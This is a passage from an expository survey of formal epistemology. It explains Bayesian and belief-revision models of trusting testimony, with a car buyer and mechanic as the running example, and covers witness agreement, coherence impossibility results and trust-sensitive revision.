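Suppose the mechanic examines the gearbox again from scratch and again reports a fault. The buyer can update step by step, putting her new belief of 0.43 and her new trust of 0.29 into the Bovens–Hartmann formulas. This gives a belief of 0.574 and a trust of 0.26. Or she can multiply the four rows of the table by the chances once more, which amounts to processing both reports together. This gives a belief of 0.556 and a trust of 0.44.

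The methods differ because the two totals omit a connection that the table includes. After his first report, the mechanic can only be reliable if the gearbox is faulty. A reliable mechanic would therefore be certain to report a fault again, so a second such report should increase trust in him. A buyer who remembers only the totals gives a reliable mechanic a 43% chance of repeating his report, so she trusts him less when he does. Her belief that the gearbox is faulty also ends up slightly too high, because she has forgotten that if it is sound, he must be a randomiser.

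Step-by-step updating also makes the order of reports matter. Suppose the mechanic finds a fault on one examination and none on the other. In this model only a randomiser contradicts himself, so the buyer should stop trusting him and go back to 0.2. If she updates step by step, she ends at 0.29 when he reports the fault first and at 0.26 when he reports it second, and either way she still gives him some chance of being perfectly reliable. Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see this dependence on order as rational. But under the correct calculation, a good mechanic who corrects one mistake loses all credibility. In Olsson's model he can keep some, because a mixed record is compatible with many degrees of reliability.

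The two methods can diverge much further in Olsson's model. Suppose the buyer again starts with a belief of 0.2 and a Beta(2,1) distribution for her trust in the mechanic, who then reports a fault in one independent examination after another. If she processes *n* such reports together, their combined likelihood ratio is *n* + 1, so her belief reaches 0.64 after six reports and keeps rising. If she updates step by step, her belief rises by less with each report and reaches only 0.48 after six. By then her mean trust is just below one half, so the seventh report lowers her belief. Every further report makes her more confident that the mechanic is a liar and the gearbox is sound.

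These must be separate examinations. If a man tells her the same thing six times, he has given her one report, but the formulas would treat it as six. Vallinder and Olsson deal with this by interpreting each message in their networks as a claim to have a new reason.

Despite these results, Merdes and colleagues think real receivers can hardly avoid updating step by step, because they can't foresee every report a source will make and would otherwise have to remember all the old reports and recompute from the beginning. They also object that a receiver who processes all the reports together never uses what she learns about the source, since the result depends only on her initial trust.

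For a single question these objections seem too strong. The buyer who carries the four rows forward gets the right answer without remembering any report. The earlier report also affects how much the later one counts, since the mechanic's first report has a ratio of 3 and his second a ratio of only 5/3. She has more to track if he reports on many cars whose condition she may learn later, because each outcome would bear on his reliability. In a simulated network where dozens of agents report to each other, tracking all this quickly becomes impractical. Step-by-step updating is best seen as a shortcut, to be judged by how often it leads to the truth.

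### Learning whom to trust

The easiest way to learn a source's reliability is to compare its reports with what turned out to be true, which Merdes and colleagues call outcome-based estimation. If a buyer's trust in the mechanic starts at Beta(2,1), finding that one report was false lowers mean trust to 0.5, and finding a second false report lowers it to 0.4.

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, object that this method assumes completely reliable outcomes. Someone has to open the gearbox, and if that is another mechanic, the buyer needs a reason to trust him. Strictly, the same problem arises with every further check, although they accept that there is an obvious practical difference between an untested pregnancy test and the later arrival of a baby.

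Often a receiver never learns whether a source's claims were true, or learns too late. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two things she can still do. She can assume that the source is moderately reliable, with about a 0.66 probability of being right, reasoning that people wouldn't bother talking to each other if they weren't right more often than wrong. Or she can use expectation-based learning, judging the source by how plausible its claims seem to her, as receivers do in the Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson models. People do something like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that an unexpected first claim affected how participants rated a second claim from the same source.

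Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested whether expectation-based learning brings a receiver closer to the truth. Each simulated receiver got ten reports on one claim from one source and updated after each. The source's true reliability and the base rate (how often the claim was true across runs) each varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and they ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. One receiver updated her trust by Olsson's formula, starting from Beta(2,1). Another kept her trust fixed at 0.66, and an ideal receiver knew the source's true reliability. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between a receiver's final belief and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and a receiver who never moved from 0.5 would score 0.25. Merdes and colleagues later added a receiver who applied the Bovens–Hartmann formulas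 step by step.

When the receivers started from 0.5, it made surprisingly little difference whether they updated their trust in the source. The Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson receivers were almost identical, and the receiver who never changed her trust did about as well. She did slightly better than the Olsson receiver when sources were right more often than not. With anti-reliable sources, all three ended up believing the wrong thing.

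A trusted liar therefore goes undetected. Suppose a buyer has no opinion about the gearbox, so that *h* is 0.5, and her mechanic always says the opposite of the truth. The gearbox is sound, but he calls it faulty. Her belief that it is faulty rises to 0.67, and her trust in him does not change. When he re-examines it and says the same, her belief rises to 0.8, and her mean trust rises to 0.7 because he has confirmed what she now thinks. After his third lie, her belief is 0.90 and her mean trust is 0.75. The formulas allow for his being a liar, but she can judge him only against beliefs that he gave her. Starting out neutral about him would not help, because with a mean trust of one half she would learn nothing about the gearbox from his reports.

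A receiver who knows neither the truth nor the source's reliability cannot accurately estimate both from the reports alone. Merdes and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem and conclude that neither model solves it.

Independent knowledge of the base rate helps. In further runs where the receivers started from the known base rate, the Olsson receiver often recognised anti-reliable sources, especially when the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false. If a buyer knows that only 5% of gearboxes in cars like this are faulty, a liar's two reports of a fault lower her mean trust to 0.43, and she then treats the next report as evidence against what it says. The Olsson receiver's errors with anti-reliable sources were noticeably smaller than the other receivers', but still large over much of the range.

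But an honest mechanic who finds one of the rare faulty gearboxes, examines it twice and reports it twice is treated the same way, because the receiver judges him by her expectations. When the base rate was extreme and the source was very reliable, the Olsson receiver did worse than the one with fixed trust, and worse than an Olsson receiver who didn't know the base rate. Both trust-learning receivers then practically ignored what their source said. So expectation-based learning helps when the receiver has good independent grounds for her expectations and the source is bad, but it does harm when the source is good and the truth is surprising.

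Communication speeds up learning but doesn't remove the difficulty. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated a network of 50 receivers over 50 rounds, in which each receiver occasionally got evidence that was right 66% of the time. Early on, receivers who communicated and updated their trust were the most confident in the true claim. Communicating receivers with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the trust-updating groups had split into lasting camps, each of which took the other's reports as evidence for its own view. This happened even though the simulated receivers had no motive to believe anything in particular. The researchers argue that isolated receivers with fixed trust, who were the slowest at first, would do best in the very long run. They disagreed about how to interpret this, since a quick answer is sometimes more useful than a certain one.

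A receiver can make a similar mistake with her own evidence. Vallinder and Olsson simulated agents whose investigations were right only 60% of the time. An agent who gets a run of wrong results begins to believe the wrong answer and to distrust herself, so she takes later correct results as further evidence that she is unreliable. Agents who overestimated their own reliability were less prone to this "spiral of distrust". Overestimating it by 0.1 raised their average gain in accuracy by 70% when their true reliability was 0.6, but by only 9% when it was 0.8. Overestimating other people's reliability rarely helped, so the result gives a buyer little reason to trust mechanics more than they deserve.

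### Three ways to discount a report

A receiver who doesn't think she can learn a source's reliability from its reports can set a discount in advance and stick to it. The simplest method is to assign the source a fixed reliability. In a model that Merdes and colleagues credit to David Schum and Judea Pearl, the receiver's doubt applies to a particular step between the fact and the report. Say the mechanic tells the buyer that he heard a grinding noise, which occurs in 80% of faulty gearboxes and 10% of sound ones. If she had heard it herself, her belief in a fault would rise from 0.2 to 0.67. But she thinks he would report a noise 90% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't. His report has a probability of 0.76 if the gearbox is faulty and 0.27 if it is sound, so her belief rises only to 0.41.

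Fixed reliability is easy to apply, and in the simulations it did about as well as the more elaborate methods. Its weakness is that it counts every further report in full. With a fixed ratio of 3, a second report of a fault raises the buyer's belief from 0.43 to 0.69, compared with 0.56 in the Bovens–Hartmann table. The larger increase would be right if the mechanic's errors were independent, but a bribe would corrupt both reports in the same way.

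Jeffrey conditionalisation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, applies when a report leaves the receiver unsure of the evidence. She decides how probable the evidence now is and averages accordingly:

new *P*(fault) = *P*(fault | noise) × new *P*(noise) + *P*(fault | no noise) × new *P*(no noise)

If the mechanic's word leaves the buyer 59% sure that there was a noise, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.67 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 0.41, or about 0.41 again. The results agree because 59% is the probability Bayes' rule gives for the noise on the figures above. Jeffrey's rule determines how a doubtful piece of evidence changes other beliefs, but the buyer must decide how doubtful the evidence is. Merdes and colleagues therefore note that the rule has no procedure for estimating trust or revising it later.

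The probability she enters for the noise must also take every report into account. If a second mechanic says that he heard nothing, and she enters a new probability based on his word alone, it replaces the old one and the first mechanic's report no longer has any effect. This gives priority to the latest report, much as AGM revision does. To avoid this, she must weigh the reports herself before applying the rule.

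The third approach comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a receiver can give weight to "faulty", to "sound" or to "faulty or sound", meaning "don't know". Glenn Shafer's discounting method shifts part of a report's weight to "don't know". Haenni and Hartmann derive it from a model in which the source reports correctly when it is reliable, and the receiver knows nothing about how it behaves otherwise. Their example is a technical sensor that can fail in various unknown ways. If a receiver thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a mechanic is reliable, his report of a fault puts a weight of 0.5 on "faulty" and leaves 0.5 on "don't know". The degree of support for a fault is then 0.5, while the degree of possibility, which also includes the weight on "don't know", is 1. The difference of 0.5 represents the receiver's ignorance about whether there is a fault.

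This suits a receiver who has no idea how common faults are, because she doesn't need a prior. If she does have one, the theory's combination rule raises her 0.2 to 0.33. The Bovens–Hartmann model gives 0.43 with *a* at 0.5 and 0.33 with *a* at 1. Since the likelihood ratio in that model falls as *a* rises, the combination rule moves her belief by the smallest amount the model allows for any given level of trust. Leaving weight on "don't know" thus has the same effect as assuming that an unreliable source would have been certain to say whatever it said. That caution is sensible with a mechanic whose motives she can't guess, but too strict with one who is merely careless.

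The difference also shows when the same mechanic reports a fault twice. If one unknown fact about him determines whether both reports are reliable, the second adds nothing under Shafer's method, because an unreliable source might repeat itself for any reason. When the reports come from different witnesses, each agreement does add support.

| Method | What the buyer has to supply | After one report of a fault | After two from the same mechanic |
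|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reliability | A likelihood ratio, here 3 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Bovens–Hartmann, reports processed together | Trust and *a*, here both 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Jeffrey conditionalisation | The new probability of what he reported | Depends on her figure | Depends on her new figure |
| Shafer's discounting | The weight of his word, here 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All of these start from some judgement of the source, but a receiver may not know how far she trusts it until she sees how she reacts to its reports. Noor and Yang (2026) propose a test of this in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. If a receiver follows Bayes' rule and accepts the stated probabilities of a message under each hypothesis, only their ratio matters, so a message that is a hundred times rarer under every hypothesis should move her just as far. Noor and Yang call this property homogeneity and treat it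 as the mark of complete trust. They represent a receiver who departs from it as not fully believing the information.

Doubt about the source breaks this pattern. Suppose the mechanic says that he reports "faulty" for 90% of faulty gearboxes and 30% of sound ones, and "cracked third gear" for 0.9% and 0.3%. Both messages have a likelihood ratio of 3. The buyer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that his figures are right, and that otherwise he would give each message one time in five, whatever the state of the gearbox. "Faulty" then raises her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.35, but "cracked third gear" leaves it at about 0.20. An honest mechanic would rarely say "cracked third gear", so when she hears it, he has probably made it up.

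## When is agreement between witnesses evidence of truth?

Suppose the buyer takes the car to a second mechanic, who also reports a fault. The first report had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised her probability from 0.2 to 0.43. If the second mechanic is equally accurate and examined the gearbox himself, his report also has a ratio of 3, and her probability rises to 0.69. If he only phoned the first mechanic and repeated what he heard, she has learned nothing new about the gearbox, and her probability should stay at 0.43.

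### Independence and collusion

In the first case the two reports are conditionally independent. This means that once the state of the gearbox is given, one report makes no difference to the probability of the other:

P(second report | first report, fault) = P(second report | fault)

P(second report | first report, no fault) = P(second report | no fault)

One independent report can still change the probability of another. Before either mechanic spoke, the buyer should have thought there was a 0.42 chance that the second would report a fault. Once the first has reported one, she should raise this to 0.56, because she now thinks a fault is more likely. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) explains that when reports are independent, one affects the probability of another only through the facts. If she opened the gearbox and saw that it was sound, the first mechanic's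 report should no longer affect what she expects from the second.

When the reports are independent, she can multiply their ratios. Otherwise she must work out how much more likely the second report is, given the first, if there is a fault than if there isn't. A mechanic who copies the first report will agree with it whether or not there is a fault, so his ratio is 1. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the second mechanic copied, his report has a ratio of about 2.5 and her probability of a fault becomes 0.65. If the chance is one in two, the ratio is about 1.5 and her probability becomes 0.52.

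Independence can fail even if the mechanics have never met. They may rely on the same faulty diagnostic computer, or the same dealer may pay them both. Suppose that three times in ten a dealer pays every mechanic in town to report a fault, and that unpaid mechanics sometimes miss faults but never invent them. Each mechanic can still be as accurate as before, so that one report raises the buyer's probability of a fault to 0.43. But if the gearbox is sound and one mechanic has reported a fault, the dealer must have paid, and the other is certain to report one too. If the gearbox is faulty, the other mechanic may be unpaid and miss the fault. The second report is therefore slightly more likely if the gearbox is sound, and it lowers the buyer's probability of a fault to 0.40.

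### Agreement on an unlikely detail

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that independent witnesses can together establish a story even if none is very believable. A false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so two false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one. He compared such a match to drawing the one white marble from a very large number, several times in a row.

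Suppose the buyer knows that one part of the gearbox is broken, and that every part is equally likely to be the broken one. Each mechanic names a part. She thinks each mechanic has only a 0.1 chance of knowing his job, and that he names the right part if he does and guesses at random if he doesn't.

| Number of parts | Chance that a given part is broken | After one mechanic names it | After two independent mechanics name it | Her trust in each mechanic after they agree |
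|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

If only two parts could be broken, two mechanics who are guessing agree half the time, and the combined likelihood ratio of their matching reports is only about 1.5. With a hundred parts, it is about 147. Two mechanics who agree that third gear is broken therefore give much better evidence than two who agree on a yes-or-no question.

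The evidence is strong because an ignorant mechanic would rarely name third gear, not because third gear rarely breaks. If ignorant mechanics blamed third gear half the time, two reports naming it would raise the probability that it is at fault only from 0.01 to 0.015, even with a hundred parts to choose from.

Collusion is a greater worry when witnesses agree on something unlikely. In the row with a hundred parts, suppose the buyer allows a 5% chance that the second mechanic copied the first. This lowers her final probability from 0.60 to 0.24, because coincidental agreement was so improbable that even a small chance of copying becomes a serious rival explanation. Shared mistakes are especially revealing. If both mechanics describe a five-speed gearbox as a six-speed one, they probably got the error from the same source.

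### Can agreement create credibility?

Lewis required each witness to have some credibility of his own. Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation. BonJour was defending coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. He wanted agreement among beliefs to justify them in the same way, even if no single belief was credible by itself.

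Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement between conditionally independent witnesses cannot make a claim more probable if they have no credibility, meaning that a single report leaves the claim's probability unchanged. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so two reports together also have a ratio of 1 and leave the probability unchanged. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different things, such as that a suspect owns a gun and that he is a professional criminal. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, illustrates the theorem with two witnesses who each toss a coin to decide what to report. If both coins land heads, the witnesses agree, but their agreement is not evidence about the event.

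According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, William Roche replies that BonJour's "no credibility" requires only that a report leave the claim no more likely true than false. Agreement can then be strong evidence. If one report raises a claim's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, a second such report, if independent, raises it to 0.99. But a report that makes a claim fifty times more probable is already very good evidence, so this reading defends BonJour's conclusion by conceding most of Lewis's point.

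Huemer later gave up his objection, as he explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. He now thinks the independence condition, which was meant to exclude witnesses who copy, was too strong. To exclude them, it is enough to require that, given the first witness's assertion of the claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

Two individually worthless reports can meet this condition. Suppose the first mechanic tosses a coin to decide what to say. The second, who knows the truth, repeats the first man's verdict if the gearbox is faulty and contradicts it if it is sound. Neither verdict alone gives the buyer any information, but if the two agree, the gearbox must be faulty, even when both mechanics call it sound. Huemer showed that every case of this kind has a similar defect: if two witnesses both fail to assert a claim, that counts as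 evidence for it. The second mechanic also has to know what the first one said, so the reports are hardly independent in BonJour's sense.

Huemer avoids the defect by redefining what it means for a witness to have no credibility alone. He now says this is so if the witness's assertion leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not make the same assertion. Agreement can still raise the probability under this definition. However, one mechanic's report must then raise the probability slightly before the buyer has heard from the other mechanic, because the other might agree. Each witness therefore has a little credibility, at least in Lewis's sense.

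Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the impossibility results do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. For example, suppose that half of all mechanics tell the truth about the gearbox and half say the opposite. The buyer's probability of a fault then stays at 0.2 whether one mechanic reports a fault or two do. Now suppose each mechanic also says which of ten makers' stamps is on the casing, and that liars name one at random. Two honest mechanics always name the same stamp, but two liars do so only one time in ten. If both mechanics report a fault and name the same stamp, the combined likelihood ratio is 10 and her probability rises to 0.71. The theorem assumes that reports are independent given the state of the gearbox alone, but these are independent only given the stamp as well. The buyer doesn't need to check the stamp, but she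 needs to know that the mechanics haven't conferred.

Poston thinks probability theory is the wrong tool here. He uses Paul Thagard's ECHO model, which scores a set of hypotheses by how many explanatory links it satisfies. With one report, "he is truthful" and "he is misleading" tie. With two agreeing reports and no sign of contact between the witnesses, the view that both are truthful and independent scores highest, at 12. This matches BonJour's intuition, but the view that both are misleading and colluding scores 11. The one-point difference comes entirely from the link between independence and the absence of observed contact. The unweighted score is also the same whether the witnesses agree on a coin toss or on a one-in-a-thousand outcome.

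### Is a more coherent story more probable?

Witnesses can support each other without saying the same thing. Suppose one mechanic says a car's odometer shows 20,000 miles, and another says its gears have the wear of 100,000. The two reports fit badly together until a third mechanic says that somebody wound the odometer back. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence can't be a guide to truth, because three claims are never more likely to be true together than two of them. But their argument leaves out the evidence that the third mechanic's report provides. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed that when reports count as evidence, three claims backed by three reports can be more probable than two claims backed by two.

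Philosophers tried to measure coherence to find out whether more coherent claims are generally more likely to be true. One measure, by David Glass and Olsson, divides the chance that all the claims are true by the chance that at least one is, so it equals 1 whenever witnesses say the same thing. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the chance that all the claims are true by what that chance would be if the claims were independent, so it is higher when witnesses agree on something less likely.

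The table of parts shows why neither measure can work in general. As the number of parts grows from 2 to 10 to 100, Shogenji's measure rises from 2 to 10 to 100, but the buyer's belief after two agreeing reports goes from 0.60 to 0.33 and back to 0.60. The Glass–Olsson measure doesn't change. Olsson's impossibility theorem of 2005 extends this to any measure that gives different scores to some cases in which two witnesses say the same thing. If the chance that each mechanic knows his job is 0.1, agreement on one of two parts leaves the buyer with a higher final belief than agreement on one of ten, 0.60 against 0.33. If the chance is 0.5, agreement on one of ten leaves the higher belief, 0.93 against 0.90. So whichever case a measure ranks as more coherent, the agreed report is less probable in that case at one of these two levels of trust.

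Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove a similar result for sets of different claims from independent, equally reliable sources. They show that four assumptions are inconsistent:

- Coherence applies to sets of reports of any size.
- Any two sets can be compared for coherence.
- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims.
- Other things being equal, more coherent information is more credible.

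Three mechanics each report a different fact about each of two cars. The upper rows of the table give the probabilities before any reports. To update, the buyer divides the probabilities in each row by the likelihood ratio once for every claim that is false in that row, then rescales.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One claim false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two claims false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
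| All three claims false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All three true, after reports with a ratio of 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All three true, after reports with a ratio of 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Accurate mechanics are unlikely to make two mistakes about the same car, so the main risk is that one claim is false, which is more probable for car A. Less accurate mechanics are more likely to make two mistakes, and the reports about car B then lose more credibility. Which car's reports are more credible therefore depends on the mechanics' accuracy, while coherence, by assumption, does not. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets of claims can be compared for coherence.

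Jonah Schupbach, Huemer and others have instead questioned what "other things being equal" should cover. Bovens and Hartmann keep the sources' reliability equal, as well as the initial chance that all the claims are true, which is 0.05 for both cars. Huemer argues that the initial probability of each separate claim should also be equal, since coherence doesn't determine it. This excludes the example, because these probabilities add up to 0.85 for car A and 1.25 for car B. Adding his condition prevents a reversal for any set of three reports.

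With four reports, a reversal is possible again. Let the chances that none, one, two, three and four claims are false be 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.45 for one car, and 0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.25 for another. Every claim can then have the same initial probability, 0.3125. But the four claims about the first car are more likely to all be true after reports with a ratio of 10 (0.79 against 0.76), and those about the second car are after reports with a ratio of 2 (0.232 against 0.225). Still more could be held constant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this may make coherence a guide to truth by definition.

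A further reply is that coherence depends on more than what the witnesses claim. Huemer points out that two men who each assert something once make the same claims as one man who asserts it twice, but only the two men support each other. Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, give another case. Two witnesses say that Jones did it, and two more say that the first two are reliable. If we consider only the claims, the second pair's statements fit the accusation no better than remarks about tomorrow's wind and the US economy would, because Jones's guilt has no connection with anyone's reliability. The two pairs' statements become connected only when we also take as given that the witnesses made these reports.

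These results matter little to a buyer who knows all the probabilities, because she can calculate her belief without measuring coherence. They matter more if she judges by how well the parts of a story fit together. Staffan Angere's simulations are somewhat reassuring, because for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable.

Coherence may be a better guide to whether witnesses are reliable than to whether their claims are true. In the table of parts, the buyer's trust in each mechanic after they agree rises from 0.11 to 0.92 as the number of parts grows, even where her belief in the claim falls. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that higher coherence on Shogenji's measure makes the witnesses more likely to be reliable in cases of this kind, though Schubert later proved that no measure does so in general. Schippers (2014), in *Coherence, striking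 agreement, and reliability*, argues that the effects of coherence and specificity on reliability need separating. The mechanics agree completely in every row, so on this view they earn more trust by naming one part in a thousand because that claim is more specific. Colluding mechanics who pick an obscure part would earn the same trust from a buyer who assumed they were independent.

### One source twice, or two sources once?

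If a car buyer can afford only two examinations, common sense favours using two different mechanics over using the same one twice. The variety-of-evidence thesis generalises this idea. It holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann showed that the thesis can fail when an unreliable source answers at random, as in their single-source model.

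Suppose the buyer starts at 0.2, gives each mechanic a 0.1 chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable one reports a fault one time in five. Two reports of a fault from the same man then persuade her more than one each from two men:

| How an unreliable mechanic behaves | One report | Two reports from one mechanic | One report each from two mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random each time | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
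| Always gives the same answer | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

A mechanic who answers at random would report a fault twice only one time in 25, so the repeated report raises her trust in the mechanic from 0.1 to 0.36, which makes both his reports more believable. With two mechanics, whether one is reliable has no bearing on whether the other is. In this simple version of the model, two reports from one mechanic are stronger evidence of a fault than one report from each of two mechanics whenever 2*a* + *r*/(1 − *r*) is less than 1, where *r* is the trust and *a* is how often an unreliable mechanic reports a fault. When both are 0.5, as in the earlier example, reports from two mechanics are stronger evidence.

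Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as random. A mechanic who is unreliable because he is bribed or his equipment is badly set up will probably make the same mistake again. Claveau therefore models an unreliable source as biased towards one answer, as in the bottom row. A second examination by the same mechanic then adds nothing, and two independent mechanics always do better. The buyer's choice thus depends on why she doubts the mechanic, since having him examine the car again can expose guessing but not bribery.

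Even with Claveau's change, the thesis can fail when sources share some but not all of their weaknesses. He found that making such sources slightly more independent sometimes weakened the evidence, but only when each was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. The thesis could therefore still be defended as a claim about reasonably trustworthy sources only.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, rule out that defence by considering what the reports are about as well as who makes them. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the previous owner raced the car. Racing can leave scored gear teeth and a burnt clutch, each of which appears in 33% of raced cars and 1% of other cars. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the mechanic is reliable. If he isn't, he is biased, and there is a 33% chance that his bias is towards finding whatever she asks about.

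In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, a possibly biased mechanic tells a woman that a car's gear teeth are scored, and her probability that the owner raced the car rises from 0.5 to 0.79. If he checks the teeth again and says the same, her probability stays at 0.79, because neither the teeth nor his bias has changed. If he instead checks the clutch and says it is burnt, her probability falls to 0.67. Even raced cars seldom have both marks, so she suspects that he would report damage whatever the car's condition, and her probability that he is biased in this way rises from 0.39 to 0.67. Less varied evidence can be stronger even when each report comes from a different, independent mechanic. In another example, two mechanics who find the same mark bring the probability that the owner raced the car to 0.85, and two who find different marks bring it to 0.79.

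These reversals occur only when a mark seldom appears without racing but is often missing after it. Many medical tests are similar, with few false positives but many missed cases. Within the model, checking the same mark again gave stronger support in 28% of the combinations of values when the reports shared a source, and in 18% when the sources were independent. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. If the mechanic who finds both marks also found a third of the same kind, the buyer's probability would fall again, to 0.57, and if he went on finding every mark she asked about, it would return to near 0.5.

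## How can an agent accept only the part of a report it trusts?

A buyer who reasons with probabilities can adjust her beliefs about the gearbox, the clutch and the paint by different amounts after one report. If she uses a belief set instead, she has to decide which parts of the report to believe. In the earlier example, the mechanic says that the gearbox is faulty and the paint is new, but she trusts the mechanic only on gearboxes.

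Under credibility-limited revision, she accepts or ignores the whole report. If she doesn't find the joint claim credible, she learns nothing about the gearbox, even though she would have believed the mechanic if he hadn't mentioned the paint.

Selective revision, which Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1999, lets her keep the claim about the gearbox. A function *f* weakens the report *p* where necessary, and she revises by the result:

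K ∘ *p* = K ∗ *f*(*p*)

K is her belief set and ∗ is AGM revision, as before, while ∘ is her actual response. In this case *f*(*p*) is "the gearbox is faulty". Credibility-limited revision is the special case in which *f*(*p*) is either *p* itself or a tautology, and revising by a tautology changes none of her beliefs.

The formula doesn't specify how she should choose *f*. Fermé and Hansson assume that *f* leaves a report unchanged whenever the report is consistent with what the receiver already believes. Under this assumption, a buyer with no opinion on whether a previous owner raced the car would have to believe anyone who told her he did. Booth and Hunter see no reason to accept information from an untrusted source just because it is consistent with one's beliefs. They instead build *f* from what the receiver thinks the source can tell apart, an idea Hunter first proposed in 2014.

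### The doctor and the diamond

In Booth and Hunter's example, a patient who has difficulty breathing visits a doctor while wearing a necklace with a jewel. The doctor tells her that she has a throat infection and that the jewel is not a diamond. Before the visit, the patient believed that she was well and that the jewel was a diamond. From the most plausible down, she ranks the four possible states as follows:

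1. well, diamond
2. ill, diamond; and, level with it, well, no diamond
3. ill, no diamond

Her trust partition for the doctor divides these states into two cells, one containing the two states in which she is ill and the other the two in which she is well. She trusts the doctor to tell which cell the actual state is in, but not to tell apart the states within a cell. Her partition for a jeweller would separate the diamond states from the others.

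When the doctor makes a report, the patient does three things:

1. She finds the states in which the report is true.
2. She adds every state that shares a cell with one of them.
3. She finds the most plausible states in this widened set and believes whatever is true in all of them.

The second step serves the same purpose as *f*. If the patient doesn't trust the doctor to tell two states apart, she treats any evidence the doctor gives for one as equal evidence for the other.

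| What the doctor says | True in | Widened to | What the patient then believes | What AGM revision alone would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are ill | Both "ill" states | The same two states | Ill, diamond | Ill, diamond |
| The jewel is not a diamond | Both "no diamond" states | All four states | Well, diamond | Well, no diamond |
| You are ill and the jewel is not a diamond | Ill, no diamond | Both "ill" states | Ill, diamond | Ill, no diamond |

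The patient believes the diagnosis and ignores the remark about the jewel, even when the doctor says both in one sentence. If the jeweller had said the same sentence, she would have believed that she was well and that the jewel was a fake. The doctor may sincerely believe that the jewel is not a diamond, and may be good at judging jewels. The partition represents only the patient's opinion of the doctor's expertise, and that opinion can be wrong.

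A partition can describe kinds of expertise that a list of topics cannot. Suppose a mechanic who has only listened to a car can tell that something in the drivetrain is damaged, but not whether it is the gearbox, the clutch or both. If he says that both are faulty, the buyer should believe only that at least one of them is. With a list of topics, her only options would be to accept the claim about the gearbox, the claim about the clutch, both or neither.

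### Properties of trust-sensitive revision

Booth and Hunter call their method trust-sensitive revision. If the receiver puts all the states in one cell, she doesn't trust the source at all, and no report changes her beliefs. If she puts every state in its own cell, she trusts the source completely, and the method becomes AGM revision. Between these extremes, she can represent broader trust by splitting cells.

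Hunter and Booth (2015), in *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision*, an earlier version of this work, also claimed that a receiver who trusts a source more broadly ends up with every belief she would have had if she had trusted it less broadly, and perhaps more. The doctor's patient is a counterexample. With no trust in the doctor, she would still believe that she was well, but she gives up that belief because she trusts the doctor. The claim does not appear in the 2018 paper.

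The widening function has five properties, which topologists know as those of a Kuratowski closure operator:

- A contradictory report stays contradictory.
- The widened report follows from the original.
- Widening a report twice has the same effect as widening it once.
- Logically equivalent reports have equivalent widenings.
- Widening "*p* or *q*" gives the same result as widening *p* and *q* separately and joining them with "or".

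A function with these five properties comes from a partition if and only if it also has a sixth, which is that a receiver who accepts a report of *p* unchanged also accepts a report of "not *p*" unchanged. Trust based on a partition has this property because a source who can always tell whether a gearbox is faulty can also always tell whether it is sound. If the buyer suspects a mechanic of inventing faults, however, she may accept "the gearbox is sound" from him and ignore "the gearbox is faulty". Her function has the first five properties but not the sixth, so selective revision allows this one-sided trust but no partition can represent it.

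Even with a partition, a receiver may accept a claim from a source who could not have convinced her of the opposite. In Booth and Hunter's example, a lamp shines brightly with two good batteries, dimly with one, and stays dark with none. A man supplied one battery, which he believes works, and his rival supplied the other and tests the lamp in private. The man trusts the rival only to tell bright, dim and dark apart. If the rival says that his own battery is dead, the man believes him. If the rival says that it works, the man keeps an open mind, because the rival may have seen a dim light and jumped to a conclusion. But the man would believe the rival if told that both batteries worked, so the rival has an incentive to overstate.

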